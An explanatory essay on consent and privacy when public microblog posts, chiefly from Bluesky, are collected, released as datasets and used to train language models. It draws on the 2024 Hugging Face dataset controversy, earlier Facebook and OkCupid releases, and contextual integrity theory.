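# Public social-media posts as AI training data: consent, user expectations and the release of conversation datasets

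## How public posts become training data

Microblogs such as X (formerly Twitter), Bluesky and Mastodon host short posts that are usually visible to anyone. Anyone who can read these posts can copy them, and researchers, companies and hobbyists copy millions. Some publish the copies as datasets, and some use them to train AI models, including the language models behind chatbots. The people who wrote the posts accepted a platform's terms of service when they signed up, and usually nobody asked for any further consent. Whether somebody should have asked depends on law, platform rules and research ethics, and on what people think they are doing when they post.

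In November 2024, many people were moving from X to Bluesky, some of them because of AI. New terms at X took effect on 15 November that let the company train its chatbot Grok on all public posts, as Digital Trends reported. Bluesky promised the same month not to train generative AI on its users' posts, but the promise bound only Bluesky. Engadget's *The suddenly hot Bluesky says it won't train AI on your posts* cited The Verge's observation that Bluesky's robots.txt, the file that lists what automated collectors should leave alone on a website, did not disallow crawlers from OpenAI or Google.

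### The million-post dataset and its successors

On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien, a "machine learning librarian" at Hugging Face, announced on Bluesky a dataset of one million public posts. Hugging Face's website hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. 404 Media's *Someone Made a Dataset of One Million Bluesky Posts* (2024) brought the release to a wider audience. Van Strien's page for the dataset, *1 Million Bluesky Posts*, listed training and testing language models first among the possible uses, and ruled out impersonation and the extraction of personal information. Nothing in the data prevented either of these. 404 Media found a user ID beside each post, and van Strien had also published a tool for searching the dataset by user ID.

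Hundreds of people replied angrily. Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, which is sympathetic to van Strien, records accusations of theft, calls for legal action and death threats. Van Strien took the data down within 12 hours. In an apology that Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024) dates to 27 November, van Strien conceded that the approach "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection". Van Strien left the empty page up so that people could continue the discussion.

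tobiasdrundridge, who opened the thread *Discussion about dataset removal* about a dataset of Bluesky posts on Hugging Face, set law and copyright aside and objected to being "treated like a resource". Others wanted posts to be used only if the people who wrote them had opted in. One commenter complained that a platform has to offer a way to delete everything a person ever posted, while on Hugging Face a request goes to whoever uploaded the data. Defenders of the dataset argued that Bluesky's network is open by design, that anyone could gather the same posts in a few hours, and that taking down an open dataset only leaves such data to companies that collect it in private. The two sides were partly arguing about different questions, since hardly any objector denied that the posts were easy to collect, but they did not accept that this amounted to permission.

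Yan looked through the critics' Bluesky profiles and found a cluster of artists and other creative workers, many with "no AI" in their biographies, and another of accounts posting adult material. Together these made up only 10–20% of the critics, and most of the rest looked like ordinary accounts. But people chose whether to join the pile-on, so the replies and the thread don't show what share of Bluesky users minded.

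After the withdrawal, other people released more copies of Bluesky posts. Within a day, a developer named Alpin Dale put up *2 Million Bluesky Posts*, with a description taken largely from van Strien's and a new closing line saying the goal was "for you to have fun :)". By 3 December, when Samantha Cole wrote 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now*, a developer named Alim Maasoglu had released a set of eight million posts, and a pseudonymous user had released one of 298 million and advised objectors not to post. Cole counted at least six others. The largest set cannot have come from a week of recording Bluesky's live feed. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) logged an average of 6.2 million new posts a day, and at that rate 298 million posts would take about seven weeks to collect. Its releaser had therefore either started recording well before the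 row or fetched older posts.

In *please remove my data*, posted on the page of the two-million-post dataset, papposilenus gave a user ID and asked for the matching posts to be removed. The request cited a line in Bluesky's *Developer Guidelines* that requires "all services" to have a way of deleting content on request. Commenters replied that a dataset is not a service. One had meanwhile looked up the account and remarked on the embarrassing information in it. The request had to identify the posts to be removed, so it also pointed strangers to them.

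### The larger dataset that caused no row

A far bigger collection had by then been public for about half a year. In *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight*, Failla and Rossetti (2024) describe the complete post histories of 4.1 million accounts, about 81% of those registered at the time, totalling 235 million posts. They had not asked the posters either, but they took more care over what they released. They replaced usernames with numbers, including inside posts, removed the posts' web addresses, truncated timestamps to the minute, and never collected biographies, pictures or registration dates.

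404 Media called this dataset anonymised, and Failla and Rossetti do too in places. The dataset's own page, *Bluesky Social Dataset* (2025), more accurately calls it pseudonymised. Codes replace the names, but someone with further information can still link the records to people. All of a person's posts carry the same number, and their wording is unchanged except for the replaced usernames. The page says people can opt out by e-mailing their username, and the maintainers promise to update the dataset, monthly if necessary, and to restrict access to earlier versions. Posts are therefore used unless the person objects, which only people who have heard of the dataset can do. Opting out also doesn't remove posts from copies that others have already downloaded.

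Three differences might explain why van Strien's dataset of one million posts caused an uproar when Failla and Rossetti's 235 million had not. The larger dataset left out names. The purposes also differed, since Failla and Rossetti wrote about misinformation and polarisation, while van Strien listed language models first. Finally, Bluesky's users learned of the smaller dataset on Bluesky itself, from an employee of an AI company, in the month when many of them had left X over AI. The episode cannot show which of these differences mattered, so it does not prove that posters object to one thing in particular.

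Most of the datasets stayed online after the dispute. Van Strien's page is still up but contains no data. alpindale's *two-million-bluesky-posts* still listed its files in early 2025, as did withalim's *bluesky-posts*, apparently the eight-million set, in April 2025. The last firm sighting of the 298-million-post set was Cole's, in December 2024. Aranym added sets of 30, 40 and 50 million posts later that month. In March 2026, Hugging Face still listed a set by noteuclaise made up of posts about the dispute. The 1 December 2024 version of the Pisa data, *Bluesky Social Dataset* (2024), is now restricted, but its January 2025 successor was open to anyone in November 2025.

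Besides withholding names, archives can restrict who has access to the data. Indiana University's *BlueSky Day 1 Archive* contains everything visible on Bluesky from its first day to April 2024, including personal information. Researchers must apply for access and state their purpose, and they should go through ethics review at their own institution. A second archive, the university's *BlueSky Archive*, has recorded the live feed since August 2023 and grows daily.

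### What is in a post record

A reader sees a name, a few lines of text and a rough time. Software receives rather more. Suppose that one person on Bluesky asks why their bread collapses in the oven, and another answers. Following the format in Bluesky's *Creating a post*, a guide for developers, a collector would get something like this for the answer (every value here is invented):

| Field | Value | Meaning |
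|---|---|---|
| text | Overproofed, I'd say. Mine did that every week I was on nights, until I started using the fridge. | The post itself |
| user ID | did:plc:examplereplyposter234567 | The fixed code for the account, which Bluesky calls a DID |
| post ID | at://did:plc:examplereplyposter234567/app.bsky.feed.post/3mexample2222 | The post's address: the user ID, the type of record and a key |
| time | 2026-03-14T05:52:08.417Z | When the poster's software created the post, in universal time |
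| language | en | Optional label |
| parent | at://did:plc:examplefirstposter234567/app.bsky.feed.post/3mexample3333 | The post that this one answers |
| root | at://did:plc:examplefirstposter234567/app.bsky.feed.post/3mexample3333 | The post that opened the thread, here the same one |

The only fields Bluesky requires in a post are the text and the time. Everything besides the text is metadata, and some fields repeat information from others. The post ID contains the author's user ID, so deleting the author column doesn't hide who wrote a post if the post IDs remain. In a reply, the parent field also contains the user ID of the person being replied to. Failla and Rossetti therefore had to assign new numbers both to posters and to the people they replied to, reposted or quoted. The time can also be unreliable because software can set it freely, and the two researchers discarded posts with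 malformed or impossible dates.

User IDs and exact times can identify a person, and so can the text of a post, which in this example shows that the poster works nights at least some weeks. The format has no field for recording whether the writer agrees to any further use. Bluesky later proposed a consent signal to fill that gap. Molly White, quoted in Business Ghana's *Bluesky users debate plans around user data and AI training*, thought the proposal was a good idea but saw one weakness in it, that scrapers would have to choose to respect the signal.

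### Firehose, API and scraping

Collectors get such records in several ways, and the differences matter for the rules discussed later. Van Strien used the firehose, a live feed of every public post on a platform. On Bluesky, each account's posts sit in a repository on a server. Every server sends out a stream of changes to its repositories, and a relay merges those streams into one, according to Bluesky's *Firehose*. Anyone may connect to the relay, and feed designers, moderation tools and search engines depend on it.

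Jetstream, a simpler version of Bluesky's firehose, takes almost no effort to use. In *Drinking from the Bluesky Firehose*, Lazaroff prints every event on the network with two lines of code and cites a figure of roughly 850 megabytes for a full day of posts. Less than a week before van Strien's release, Willison described in *Bluesky WebSocket Firehose* how an AI model had taken about ten seconds to write a web page that displayed the feed. Van Strien's script did little more than connect, keep the fields it needed and save posts in batches of 100,000. At 6.2 million posts a day, users publish a million in under four hours.

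An API, an interface through which a program requests data from a platform, is slower than the firehose because the collector has to request each item. Failla and Rossetti used Bluesky's API. They started with the followers of the company's official account, then requested those accounts' followers, and so on until they found no new accounts. They then requested every account's posts, splitting the work across ten machines. The firehose delivers only new posts, whereas the API also returned posts from a year earlier.

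Scraping means running a program that loads a site's pages as a visitor would and copies what appears. Failla and Rossetti describe it as time-consuming, easily broken by a change to the site, and often against the platform's terms. Many of van Strien's critics said that he had scraped their posts, but Yan objects that nobody scraped anything, since Bluesky offers the feed to anyone. Yan is right about that, but it shows only that Bluesky permitted the collection, not whether the posters did. Mastodon's posts are spread over thousands of servers with no central access point. Most are just as visible to a human reader, but *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* points out that gathering them all is much harder.

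### Why developers want replies

A developer trains a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of a text and adjusting the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more probable. Books and news articles are good material for learning to write, but less useful for learning to answer, because they contain little back-and-forth between people. Reply threads consist entirely of such exchanges, and the parent field records which post each reply answers.

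Turning a thread into training data takes a short program. It starts from a reply, follows the parent fields up to the root, and puts the posts in order. The last post becomes the response and everything before it the prompt. In the example above, the question about bread is the prompt and the remark about the fridge is the response. A chain of $n$ posts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ yields $n-1$ such pairs, and training makes this sum as small as possible:

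$$L = -\sum_{k=2}^{n} \log P(p_k \mid p_1, \dots, p_{k-1})$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the actual reply, given the conversation up to that point. When several people reply to the same post, the developer gets several responses to one prompt and can roughly rank them by number of likes.

Of the 235.6 million posts in the Pisa dataset, 87.7 million (37%) are replies. Each reply forms a pair with the post it answers if that post is also in the dataset. Most pairs contain the words of two people, so consent from one would cover only that person's words.

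Van Strien's million posts contained at most 300 million characters, because Bluesky limits each post to 300, while developers of leading models train on trillions of words. According to Yan, several AI practitioners pointed out this difference at the time. They were right that the set could barely have changed a large model, though it was enough for smaller jobs such as training a spam filter or adjusting a model's tone. Their argument also doesn't apply to a dataset hundreds of times larger, and it doesn't answer someone who objects to being included at all.

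### From research corpora to company policy

Researchers used public posts as training data before today's chatbots existed. Alan Ritter, Colin Cherry and Bill Dolan collected about 1.3 million Twitter conversations for *Unsupervised Modeling of Twitter Conversations* (2010), which studied how people take turns. A year later, in *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, they built a program that wrote replies by treating each one as a kind of translation of the post it answered. Reddit, a site of discussion forums with long comment threads, then became the larger source. Yizhe Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft trained DialoGPT (2019), a conversational model, on 147 million exchanges from Reddit comments posted between 2005 and 2017.

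Those projects relied on platforms that gave data away or did not guard it closely. Twitter let researchers share only the IDs of posts, so each recipient had to fetch the text again through the API. This made sharing awkward, but it also meant that recipients could not fetch posts their writers had deleted. In early 2023, Twitter and Reddit both announced an end to free use of their APIs. Once Twitter's API became expensive, the lists of IDs lost most of their use.

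Platforms had meanwhile recognized the commercial value of the posts. Reddit licensed its content to Google and OpenAI in 2024. X trained Grok on its users' posts, and in March 2025 xAI, which makes Grok, bought X. In June 2025 X changed its developer terms to forbid others from using its content to train large AI models. Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train*, interprets the change as protecting a commercial asset that X might later sell through exclusive deals, which is a plausible guess. Under the new terms, X and any company it chose could still train on users' posts. Bulk copies still circulate. In April 2025 one Hugging Face account, gk4u, listed two datasets of X material with 551 million and 613 million rows, each about twice the size of the largest Bluesky set of the year before.

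Bluesky, by contrast, has made its data easier to download in bulk. In August 2026 it announced that Jetstream now keeps an archive of the whole network, which developers can download from any point in the past (Bluesky, 2026). The archive requires an access token because of bandwidth, but the live feed still requires no login. Bluesky's *Network Replay with Jetstream* explains how to take a snapshot of every matching record "ready to load somewhere". The platform now, in effect, offers a documented service for obtaining the kind of data that a hobbyist published as a provocation in 2024.

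Unlike the hobbyists' files on Hugging Face, the service's stream includes deletion notices. According to Bluesky's *Jetstream SDK*, a collector learns from these notices that an account is gone and that its records should be removed too. Collectors still decide whether to act on them, and Bluesky said in 2024, in a statement that Slashdot reproduced, that it could not enforce users' consent choices outside its own systems.

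### Three acts and four roles

People on both sides of the 2024 dispute said "using our data" for three distinct activities: collection (copying posts), release (publishing the copies for others) and training (fitting a model to them). The parties involved are the poster, the collector, the releaser and the developer who trains the model. Van Strien was both collector and releaser, and there is no sign that he trained a model. X collects posts and trains on them without releasing a dataset. A company that records Bluesky's firehose for its own model does the same, but the posters have no relationship with it and will probably never learn its name.

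Release is the only one of the three acts that posters can see, which partly explains who gets the blame. Van Strien's defenders complained that he was punished for openness while private collectors were left alone. They had a point, but release does harm of its own. It turns passing posts into a fixed file that anyone can search, and deleting the original post does not remove the copy.

Collecting public posts raises the question of what people allow when they post publicly. People who let anyone read a post may or may not also be letting someone copy everything they have posted. The answer may depend on whether the platform offered the data or the collector took it against the platform's terms.

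Whoever releases a dataset of public posts decides which identifiers stay in, who may download the files, and whether deleting a post or asking to be removed has any effect. These decisions apply to everyone in the dataset, and the releaser is responsible for those people despite never meeting them.

Training raises a different problem, because the developer may no longer need the posts once the model exists. One person who wrote to van Strien asked whether anyone had already trained on the data and, if so, whether they would discard the resulting model. Taking down the dataset could not settle either point. The broader questions are whether developers may use what people wrote to one another to build a product that generates text, and what, if anything, a poster can still withdraw afterwards.

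## What makes a post public

Both sides in the Bluesky dispute agreed that the posts were public but drew opposite conclusions. The word "public" has at least four senses. A post may be public because anyone can open it, because its writer was addressing everyone, because it concerns something the public has a stake in, or because anyone is free to reuse it.

A text can be public in one sense and not in another. One developer listed their name, address and phone number as contact details on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone could open the page, but the developer presumably meant the details for people with questions about the code. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers later extracted them from a language model. A leaked tax file may be of great public concern although nobody wrote it for the public,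 and a bestselling novel is written for the public but isn't free to reuse. *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (2023) points out that someone else may have put a person's details online, sometimes out of malice.

Anyone can open the reply about bread that collapses in the oven, in which the writer mentions having worked nights. The writer is answering one person's question, though others are welcome to read the reply, and it is not a matter of public concern. Nothing in the record shows whether anyone may reuse it.

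### The "already public" argument

People who defend the collection and release of posts often say that the data was already public. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Anyone may read the post.
2. What anyone may read, anyone may copy.
3. What anyone may copy, anyone may release in a dataset and use to train a model.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "may", which can mean "is able to" or "is allowed to". If it means "is able to", all three premises are roughly true of an open microblog, but they show only that nothing prevents the release. The defenders want to conclude that the release is allowed, and for that the second and third premises need separate justification. Two well-known releases of social-media data relied on this argument, and in both, even the first premise was partly false.

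### Tastes, Ties, and Time

In March 2006, research assistants working for sociologists at Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, began saving the Facebook profiles of all 1,640 first-year students at one college. Facebook and the college had given permission and Harvard's ethics board had approved the project, but nobody asked the students. The team added housing records and repeated the download each year until 2009. It released the first year's data in September 2008 under the name "Tastes, Ties, and Time", partly because the US National Science Foundation, which funded the project, required grant holders to share data. The team removed the names, delayed releasing the list of students' cultural tastes until 2011, and made applicants promise not to identify anyone.

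The college's identity stayed secret for only a few days. In *But the data is already public*, Zimmer (2010) describes how he worked it out without opening the dataset. The codebook, a guide to the data that anyone could download, gave the size of the class. Together with the team's public remarks, this narrowed the field to seven colleges, and only Harvard offered the listed combination of majors. Zimmer did not try to identify any students, but several would have been easy to find. Five US states and at least seven nationalities each had a single student in the data, and anyone who recognised one of these students could also have looked up that student's political views. The team stopped approving requests for the data within two weeks of the release, and the dataset was still offline in May 2010.

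Jason Kaufman, who led the project, replied that the team had taken nothing that was "not otherwise available on Facebook". That was true only for the research assistants, because Facebook let students show their profiles only to their own college network, and the assistants belonged to it. According to the project's own codebook, a profile counted as public or private only from the point of view of the assistant who had downloaded it. Some students who had restricted their profiles to Harvard therefore probably ended up in a dataset meant for outsiders. Zimmer could not tell how many of the 1,446 profiles the assistants could view were restricted this way.

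### The OkCupid release

Emil Kirkegaard, a master's student in Denmark, and Julius Daugbjerg Bjerrekær took far less care with the second release. In May 2016, they published data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid. They had scraped usernames, ages, locations, sexual orientations and answers to the site's 2,600 most popular questions, which covered drug use, infidelity and sexual tastes. They had not asked OkCupid or its users for permission, and no ethics board had reviewed the project. When asked on Twitter whether he had anonymised the data, Kirkegaard answered, "No. Data is already public."

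Some of the OkCupid data was already public. Photos, ages and profile texts turned up in Google searches, according to Hackett (2016), in *Researchers Caused an Uproar By Publishing Data From 70,000 OkCupid Users*. Answers to questions were visible only to logged-in users who had answered the same question themselves. Vice's *70,000 OkCupid Users Just Had Their Data Published* acknowledged that the data was arguably public anyway, since any user could see it after signing in and it included no direct messages. But people who downloaded the dataset could read users' answers, including those about sex, without giving their own in return, as the site required.

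Retraction Watch's *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016) reproduces Kirkegaard's two reasons for keeping the usernames. He said that the team had forgotten to collect the profile texts and could use the names to fetch them later. He also found the names themselves interesting, for instance to test whether people who put "hot" in theirs think they are more attractive. He accepted that these reasons might not outweigh the loss of privacy and that a later version might drop the names. By then Scott Weingart, a digital humanities specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, had said that he could link more than 10,000 of the users to their real names. The data's host removed the file on 13 May, two days after learning that it might identify people. OkCupid filed a copyright claim the same evening, and the host then closed the whole project.

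The Facebook and OkCupid datasets both contained material from behind a barrier, such as a college network or a login. Most microblog posts have no such barrier, so the first premise usually holds for them, and the two datasets are imperfect precedents. Zimmer (2015), in *Research Ethics in the Big Data Era*, found researchers using the same defence for Twitter, where it is stronger. An objection to collecting open posts therefore has to challenge the second or third premise.

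### From reading to copying

Kaufman defended the Facebook project by arguing that someone who sits in a public square and takes notes on passers-by does not need their consent. Zimmer replied that the note-taker sees only people who happen to be there, cannot watch all of them at once, and learns only what is visible. Kaufman's team worked from a list of names, tried to cover an entire class, collected data again every year, and recorded home states, politics and sexual interests.

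Zimmer's reply is about large-scale, systematic collection, and it also applies to open posts. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, makes a similar point with a supermarket example. Ten shoppers who each glance into someone's cart on different days learn very little, but one party that records all ten carts learns a good deal about that person, which makes the collection more intrusive even though no single observation is.

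Lawyers call the protection lost here practical obscurity. Information has this protection when anyone is entitled to see it but few people will take the trouble to find it. The US Supreme Court relied on the idea in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a compiled criminal record even though anyone could inspect many such entries in courthouses around the country. Court files that moved from paper to the web lost much of the same protection. They had already been public, but a neighbour who wanted to read them had to travel to the courthouse and ask for them.

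Old microblog posts have some practical obscurity because, although a colleague could scroll back through two years of someone's replies, hardly anyone does. A dataset that people can search by user ID removes the need to scroll. Its release helps casual searchers more than determined ones, because looking up a name in a file takes less effort than writing a collection program. Kaufman asked why a hacker would bother with his dataset when Facebook itself was there, and van Strien's defenders argued much the same. They were right that a determined person gains little from a release.

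That difference is shrinking now that AI models write such programs in seconds. Nissenbaum would resist the conclusion that posters have no obscurity left to lose, since she holds that people who justify pooling data by pointing to what technology allows confuse what is possible with what is defensible. So the ease of collecting posts explains why posters need a norm against misuse, and doesn't show that they have no claim to one. But such a norm protects people less than the inconvenience of collecting posts once did, because anyone can break it unseen.

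### Contextual integrity

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately, rather than on whether it is public. The theory divides social life into distinct contexts, such as medicine, education and friendship, each with its own purposes and norms about who passes on what. A flow of information respects privacy if it follows the legitimate norms of its context. A flow has five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition on which it is passed on (Nissenbaum's "transmission principle").

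A patient who tells a doctor about a symptom in confidence gives up no privacy. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, both the recipient and the condition under which the information is shared have changed, and the disclosure breaks a norm. Consent is one of many such conditions, along with confidentiality, a legal duty, a sale, and the kind of reciprocity that OkCupid enforced.

Breaking a norm counts against a new practice but does not prove it wrong, because some new practices are improvements. Nissenbaum therefore adds a second stage, which weighs the interests of the people affected, wider values such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes of the context. She presumes in favor of existing norms because she takes them to be settled compromises. She concedes that critics may find this naive, since powerful people have a large influence on which practices become established.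 Kumar et al. (2024) complain that earlier privacy studies engaged only with the first, descriptive stage, which can show that a practice is new but not that it is wrong.

Zimmer (2018) applied both stages to OkCupid. The release broke the site's norms, and he could find no benefit to its users or to the purposes of a dating site that would make up for it. This verdict is easy to accept for answers about sex with usernames attached. A remark about bread tests the theory better:

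| | On the timeline | In a downloadable dataset | In a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The baker | The baker | Usually nobody identifiable |
| Sender | The baker | The releaser | The developer, through the model |
| Recipient | The person who asked, followers, passers-by | Anyone who downloads the file | Anyone who asks the chatbot something |
| Type of information | A baking tip and a passing remark about night shifts | The same words with a user ID and exact time, next to the baker's other posts | General patterns of advice, occasionally a memorised passage |
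| Condition | Open to read in its thread while the baker leaves it up | Open to copy and keep, whatever the baker later does | Available without the thread or the baker's name |

When the post moves into the dataset, only the subject stays the same. The change in the type of information is the easiest to miss because the post's wording is identical. But a reader can now combine the remark about night shifts with everything else in the file from that account.

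Software has a place in the original context, since the feeds and search engines that run on the firehose help posters and readers find one another. A file on Hugging Face, however, mostly serves people outside the conversation. The release therefore departs from the norm, and the second stage is to judge whether it was worth it. Failla and Rossetti could point to research on misinformation, and they withheld the usernames. Van Strien left the user IDs in, which exposed posters to more risk and did little to help train language models, since arbitrary codes would have linked the replies just as well.

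Training involves two flows of information, one from the poster to the developer and one from the model to its users. If the chatbot tells someone to try the fridge, the second flow carries no information about the baker, and contextual integrity gives little reason to object to it. The first flow carries the baker's words, but the developer could have read them on the timeline anyway. Training changes how the words are used, but use is not one of the five parameters. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add it, and that she is increasingly persuaded.

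Samaritans Radar supports Datta. This app scanned the tweets of a user's Twitter contacts for signs that they might be suicidal. *Contextual Consent* (Norval and Henderson, 2017) recounts that the app closed within days of its launch after complaints about privacy. People objected to the screening, even though the tweets were already public and the app did not change them. The five parameters can still explain the objection if the app's guess about someone's mental state counts as a new type of information, but that explanation works less well for a chatbot, which need not infer anything about the poster.

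### Text intended for the public

Drawing on contextual integrity, Brown and colleagues argue that developers who want to claim that a language model preserves privacy should train it only on text that people explicitly produced for public use.

Language models can memorise passages from their training data, especially unusual ones, and reproduce them. Researchers got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output a person's full name, address and phone number. To reduce this risk, developers can filter private details out of the text or train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the finished model.

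Brown and colleagues argue that neither filtering nor differential privacy works reliably for ordinary language. Filters catch a phone number in the usual format but miss a hint about a divorce. Differential privacy protects individual records, but a secret may be spread over several people's records. In their example, Alice tells Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob mentions it to Charlie. A developer who removes everything Alice wrote still has Bob's message. Since no algorithm can tell which sentences are safe in which context, the developer's remaining safeguard is to choose text that was meant for the public.

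The criticism of the two techniques is convincing, but the rule is hard to apply to a microblog. Brown and colleagues admit that separating text intended for the public from the rest is difficult. A scientist announcing a result clearly wants strangers to read it, but the baker probably gave no thought to anyone outside the thread. A strict reading of the rule excludes most of what people write on Bluesky. But if posting on an open account counts as evidence that the text was intended for the public, the rule excludes almost nothing.

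People who intend a post for a wide audience also may not accept every use of it. An illustrator may want everyone to see a drawing and still object to anyone training a model on it. Brown and colleagues are concerned with privacy, and their rule would not help this illustrator or the people on Hugging Face who complained of being treated as a resource.

### The case for free reuse

The web depends on copying, which is a better argument for free reuse than the claim that the data was already public. Search engines copy pages to index them, and archives keep pages that would otherwise vanish. Journalists quote posts without asking, and if they had to ask, people in the news could block coverage of themselves. A rule strict enough to stop a hobbyist's dataset could easily stop these uses too. Even Zimmer, who criticised both releases, opposes a blanket ban on quoting tweets because he thinks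 it could be paternalistic towards people who craft their posts for an audience and deserve recognition as authors.

Research is a further reason. The Harvard data helped sociologists study how friendships and behaviour change together, as Bit by Bit's *Tastes, Ties, and Time* notes, and few earlier datasets had covered a whole community over several years. Asking everyone first can bias the sample, because the people who agree may differ from those who don't. Norval and Henderson want researchers to seek consent, but concede that doing so introduces this bias.

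Finally, people who post on X can choose to lock their accounts so that only approved followers see what they write. The argument goes that someone who could have done this and didn't has accepted an audience of strangers and the consequences. Many participants in one study that Norval and Henderson cite took this view of people who leave their data unprotected.

These arguments are good for particular kinds of copying but weaker for copying in general. A search engine leads readers back to the original post, and a reporter chooses a post and is accountable for using it, but someone who releases a million posts does neither. The value of research is a reason to give researchers access, and an archive like Indiana University's does that without offering the files to everyone.

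The option to lock an account is the hardest argument to answer, because it makes leaving an account open look like a decision. But the setting offers only approved followers or the whole world, and many people want strangers to read and reply to their posts without wanting anyone to compile them. Bluesky did not offer locked accounts when van Strien collected his million posts. Its users could have chosen not to post, but that would have meant giving up much more than locking an account does.

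### A flood, a locked account and a politician

Someone trapped by a flood might post their address and ask for help. The post is open to all, addresses everyone and is of public concern, and its writer wants strangers to copy it. For the 2015 flood in Chennai, India, researchers built a system that sorted tweets into types, such as requests for help and warnings, and mapped them. Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Ethical Risks of Analyzing Crisis Events on Social Media*, accept that such analysis can help save lives, but they doubt that the posters consented to it. They hold that collecting crisis posts without dedicated consent and careful consideration severely violates privacy.

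That standard is too demanding during a rescue, because people stranded on a roof don't want rescuers to wait for a consent form. It is much more persuasive after the flood, when a dataset may still hold the address next to an account of the person's injuries or grief, though the reason for spreading the address is gone. Under contextual integrity, the poster shared the address on the condition that it would bring help. Anyone who releases the dataset with the address in it ignores that condition, and a developer training a chatbot has no use for the address.

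A follower can copy the text of a locked post into an open one. Anyone can then read it, but only because the follower broke the condition on which the writer shared it. Harvard's research assistants did much the same when they saved profiles that students had restricted to the college. A collector who records the firehose sees only an ordinary post by the follower and cannot know where the words came from, so it would be unfair to blame the collector for copying it. Once the original writer complains, the releaser does know, and can no longer defend including the post by saying it was public. Removing all of the writer's own posts would leave the copy in the dataset, because it carries the follower's user ID. The follower may still have had good reason to copy the text, for instance if the locked account belonged to an official who was boasting about taking bribes.

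Politicians' posts about votes in parliament are the easiest to justify reusing. Voters expect to know how their representatives vote, and Nissenbaum considers this a flow of information that violates nobody's privacy. Journalists may quote such a post, and archivists may keep it even if the politician deletes it. This applies only to what politicians write in their public role. A politician's post about a daughter's illness is about someone who holds no office. Most people who reply to politicians hold no office either, and anyone who collects whole threads also collects their replies.

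The public's interest in a politician's post is also a better reason to archive it than to train on it. An archive keeps the wording with the name and date, so voters can hold the politician to what they said, while a chatbot trained on the post usually won't reproduce any of these details. Training on the post is still unlikely to invade anyone's privacy, since the politician wrote it for as many people as possible, and would pass the test Brown and colleagues propose.

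## What counts as consent

A collector who cannot justify copying posts on the grounds that they are public may argue instead that the posters consented. Collectors usually cite something people did for another reason, such as signing up to a platform, or something people didn't do, such as filling in an objection form, but neither clearly amounts to consent.

### Five conditions

A poster's consent to the use of a post has to be:

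- informed: the poster knows who wants the post, what they will do with it and what might follow
- specific: it covers a particular use, so agreeing to a study of misinformation is not agreeing to a chatbot
- free: the poster can refuse without losing something they depend on
- expressed by an act: the poster does something that means yes
- revocable: the poster can change their mind later, and doing so has some effect

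EU data-protection law has a similar list of conditions. Suppose a researcher asks the baker who blamed a collapsed loaf on overproofing for permission to publish that reply, without a name, in a dataset that anyone may use to train chatbots. The researcher explains that the baker may ignore the message, or withdraw consent until 1 June. If the baker writes back "fine by me", all five conditions hold.

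Notice and licences are often mistaken for consent. Notice means telling people what will happen. Consent requires it, because nobody can agree to something they have not heard of, but a notice shows only what the platform or collector did, not whether anyone agreed. A licence is permission to do what copyright would otherwise forbid, and users grant one at sign-up so that the platform can display their posts. It covers the wording of a post but not the people mentioned in it, so someone who writes about a colleague's illness can license the text but cannot consent for the colleague.

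Whether silence suggests consent depends on whether the person heard the question. When the chair of a meeting asks for objections, silence is informative because everyone in the room can hear the request. Bluesky's users had no chance to object before van Strien released a million of their posts.

The table applies the five conditions to what platforms and collectors might treat as a yes:

| | Informed | Specific | Free | Expressed by an act | Revocable |
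|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting terms of service | Rarely | No | Only if leaving costs little | Yes | By leaving, if at all |
| No rule against collectors in robots.txt | No | No | The poster has no say | No | By the site, not the poster |
| Not using an opt-out form | Only if the person heard of it | Sometimes | Usually | No | Yes, for future use |
| "Allow" in a machine-readable preference | Partly | By broad category | Yes | Yes | Yes, for future use |
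| "Yes" to a direct request | If the request is honest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until a stated date |
| A community's vote | Partly | Yes | Not for those outvoted | Only by those who voted yes | By another vote |

### Terms of service

Accepting terms of service is at least an act that the platform can prove took place. But the same click covers displaying posts, removing abusive ones, selling advertisements and training models, and people make it before they have posted anything. Terms also change after people accept them, and someone who joined Twitter in 2010 did not agree to anything about Grok at the time. Anyone who rejected X's new terms in November 2024 had to leave the platform and give up their followers and years of conversations.

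The agreement is also only between the baker and Bluesky, so a stranger who records Bluesky's firehose cannot cite it as consent. At most, Bluesky's terms show that the company may pass the posts on.

In autumn 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tried to obtain broad permission through its terms. These concerned the websites of businesses with Meta accounts rather than people's posts, but they relied on the same kind of acceptance. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026) reproduces the clause, which begins "You authorize us" and lists scrapers, bots and crawlers. Cole's *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (2026) quotes the terms as allowing Meta to use what it collected to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products.

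The terms were due to take effect on 30 October. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) describes how Meta changed, postponed and then removed them. On 16 October, a day after the journalism site Nieman Lab first reported on the terms, Meta deleted the word "train" and limited its use of collected material to "advertising and business products". On 23 October it postponed the start to 20 November. On 5 November it took the text down and announced that the changes would not take effect on 20 November. By then, courts in Norway and Brazil had issued preliminary injunctions against the terms.

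Meta set no new date for its updated business and ad terms, and its existing terms remain in force. This is a limited victory for the critics, because the current advertising terms already let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training, according to Southern (2026), in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*.

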